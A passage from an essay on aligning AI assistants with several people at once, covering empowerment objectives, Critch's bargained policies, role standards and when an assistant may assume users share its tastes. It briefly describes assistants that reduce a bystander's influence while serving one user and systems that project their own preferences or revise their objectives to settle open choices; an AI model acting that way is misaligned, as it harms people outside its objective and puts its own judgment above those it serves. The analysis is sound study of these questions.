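An assistant can harm people its objective leaves out. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in grid worlds to increase one user's empowerment, meaning how much the user's actions affect what happens next. The assistants could move boxes that blocked people's paths. A bystander ended up with less influence than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same. Yang and colleagues did not test an objective that included both people, so their results don't show how well Heitzig and Potham's sum would prevent this harm.

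### Bargained policies

People who will share a system could instead agree on its policy in advance. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies two parties who know each other's utilities and beliefs, and who still disagree about the facts. Critch proves that, to be Pareto-optimal by both parties' own expectations, a policy must at each step maximise

w_1 × P_1 × E_1(U_1) + w_2 × P_2 × E_2(U_2).

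The starting weights w_1 and w_2 come from the bargain. P_i is the probability that party i's beliefs assigned to the machine's observations so far, given its actions, and E_i(U_i) is the utility that party i now expects.

Alice expected the cake to be red and Bob expected it to be green, each with 90% confidence. Suppose they start with equal weights. If the cake looks red, the weights shift to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, because she gave red a 90% chance and he gave it 10%. Giving Alice the whole cake, worth 30 to her, now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it, worth 20 to each, scores 20, so the robot gives her all of it. With fixed equal weights, giving her the whole cake would score 15, and the robot would split it.

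Changing the weights therefore carries out the bet both parties preferred beforehand. In Critch's proof, the machine acts as though a hidden coin toss had decided both whose beliefs are true and whose utility counts. Seeing a red cake makes it more likely that the coin favoured Alice. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

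The weights can shift drastically. If the robot sees ten red cakes in a row, and each party had treated the colours as independent, the ratio of their weights becomes 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to one. Bob's wishes then count for almost nothing in later decisions, including ones unrelated to cake. He might have agreed to this arrangement only because he thought such an outcome was practically impossible.

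Critch points out that Pareto optimality is a weak condition, because a machine that serves only Alice also meets it. If Bob could do better with a machine of his own, he will not agree to share one on those terms. Critch's result extends to more than two parties, but they still have to negotiate the weights.

Bargaining alone doesn't prevent projection either. If the system uses u_0 for both parties' utilities and they share beliefs, the weighted sum reproduces the system's own ranking. The system has to learn what the parties want, and Critch suggests assistance games for this. But Ben loses his reason to be honest once he shares the system with Dana, because he may gain influence by exaggerating how much a decision affects him.

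### Agreed standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards for their social roles, negotiated by the people they affect, instead of with anybody's preferences. For example, self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants or that a preference in one situation carries over to another. It helps the person make informed choices and avoids harming others on the person's behalf.

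The office could agree that the assistant must ask when it can, and otherwise order what visitors most often choose. The assistant can then act without relying on its own taste, even when it knows nothing about Ben. It still has to learn Ben's preferences to serve him well, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat that as separate from learning how to assist. They argue that people can agree on a limited set of standards more easily than on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

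Where people cannot agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following the standards they would have agreed on, or giving each party its own system if that system has little effect on others. A system that predicts a hypothetical agreement could still project, by assuming that people would accept whatever it considers reasonable. Standards can also produce Pareto-inferior results in particular cases, meaning that some people could be better off without anyone being worse off. If an office has agreed that everyone at a meeting gets the same drink, the rule may be easy to follow, but some visitors will miss out on their favourite even when it could have been served.

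Wang (2025) replies in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that role standards can leave a choice undecided. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. One sign is that a small improvement to one option does not settle the choice, although it would if the options were equally good. Wang argues that a system that adds up weighted scores cannot recognise such cases, because one option's total is always higher or the totals are equal.

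Suppose the standards require the assistant to respect Ben's tastes and protect his sleep. Late in the day, coffee scores 8 for taste and 3 for sleep, while herbal tea scores 4 for taste and 8 for sleep. Coffee has the higher weighted score if taste gets more than about 56% of the weight. If any weight from 45% to 65% is defensible, the standards do not settle the choice. Raising coffee's taste score to 8.2 lowers the threshold to about 54%, which is still within that range, so the choice remains open.

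Wang suggests that a system could detect such cases by using several scoring models with slightly different weights and acting only when they agree. Wang has not tested this. When the models disagree, the system can ask a person, pick at random, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference. Revising its objectives would let the system's preferences decide what the standards left open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues already say a good assistant should admit that some choices are hard, so Wang's reply matters most when a system has to act and nobody is available to decide.

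| Response | What the system must know | Can the result be Pareto-inferior? | How does it handle several people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | A prior over wants and a model of how people choose | Yes, if either is badly wrong | It needs a separate aggregation rule |
| Preserving options | Which goals each person could reach | Yes, because it ignores what they want | It favours people with few options |
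| Bargained policy | Each party's preferences and beliefs | Not by the parties' own expectations | The parties negotiate weights, which then shift |
| Role standards | The standards and how they apply | Yes, if a rule suits the case badly | The people affected agree on the standards |

### When is projection still a reasonable default?

The drinks calculation also shows when a system may simply assume that somebody shares its taste. Projection is reasonable when

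(the chance that the person disagrees) × (the loss if they do) < the cost of finding out.

The assistant that gave tea a probability of 0.97 went wrong because it took that figure from its own taste. If comparisons with earlier visitors had shown that 97% shared its preference, ordering tea without asking would have been sensible. A system therefore has to use evidence about people to estimate how similar their preferences are to its own.

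Whether the assistant should ask depends just as much on the stakes. If the wrong drink could cause an allergic reaction, with a loss of 100 instead of 1, even a 3% chance of error would mean an expected loss of 3, so the assistant should ask. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise think a single reward function is adequate in narrow contexts such as buying groceries, where people know how to weigh price against quality.

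A wrong guess causes a smaller loss when it is easy to correct. If the loss from exchanging Ben's drink is only 0.1, the assistant can reasonably serve tea first even if there is a 40% chance he wants coffee, because the expected loss of 0.04 is less than the loss from asking. But this works only if Ben notices the mistake and says so. The analysts in Anthropic's trial usually adopted the agent's choice, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that a system guessed correctly.

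When the system cannot ask, it should still prefer evidence about similar people, or an agreed standard, to its own taste. For example, an unconscious patient cannot answer questions, yet the stakes are high and a mistake may be irreversible. A medical system should look for the patient's recorded wishes, or consult people who know the patient, before it relies on what it would choose itself.
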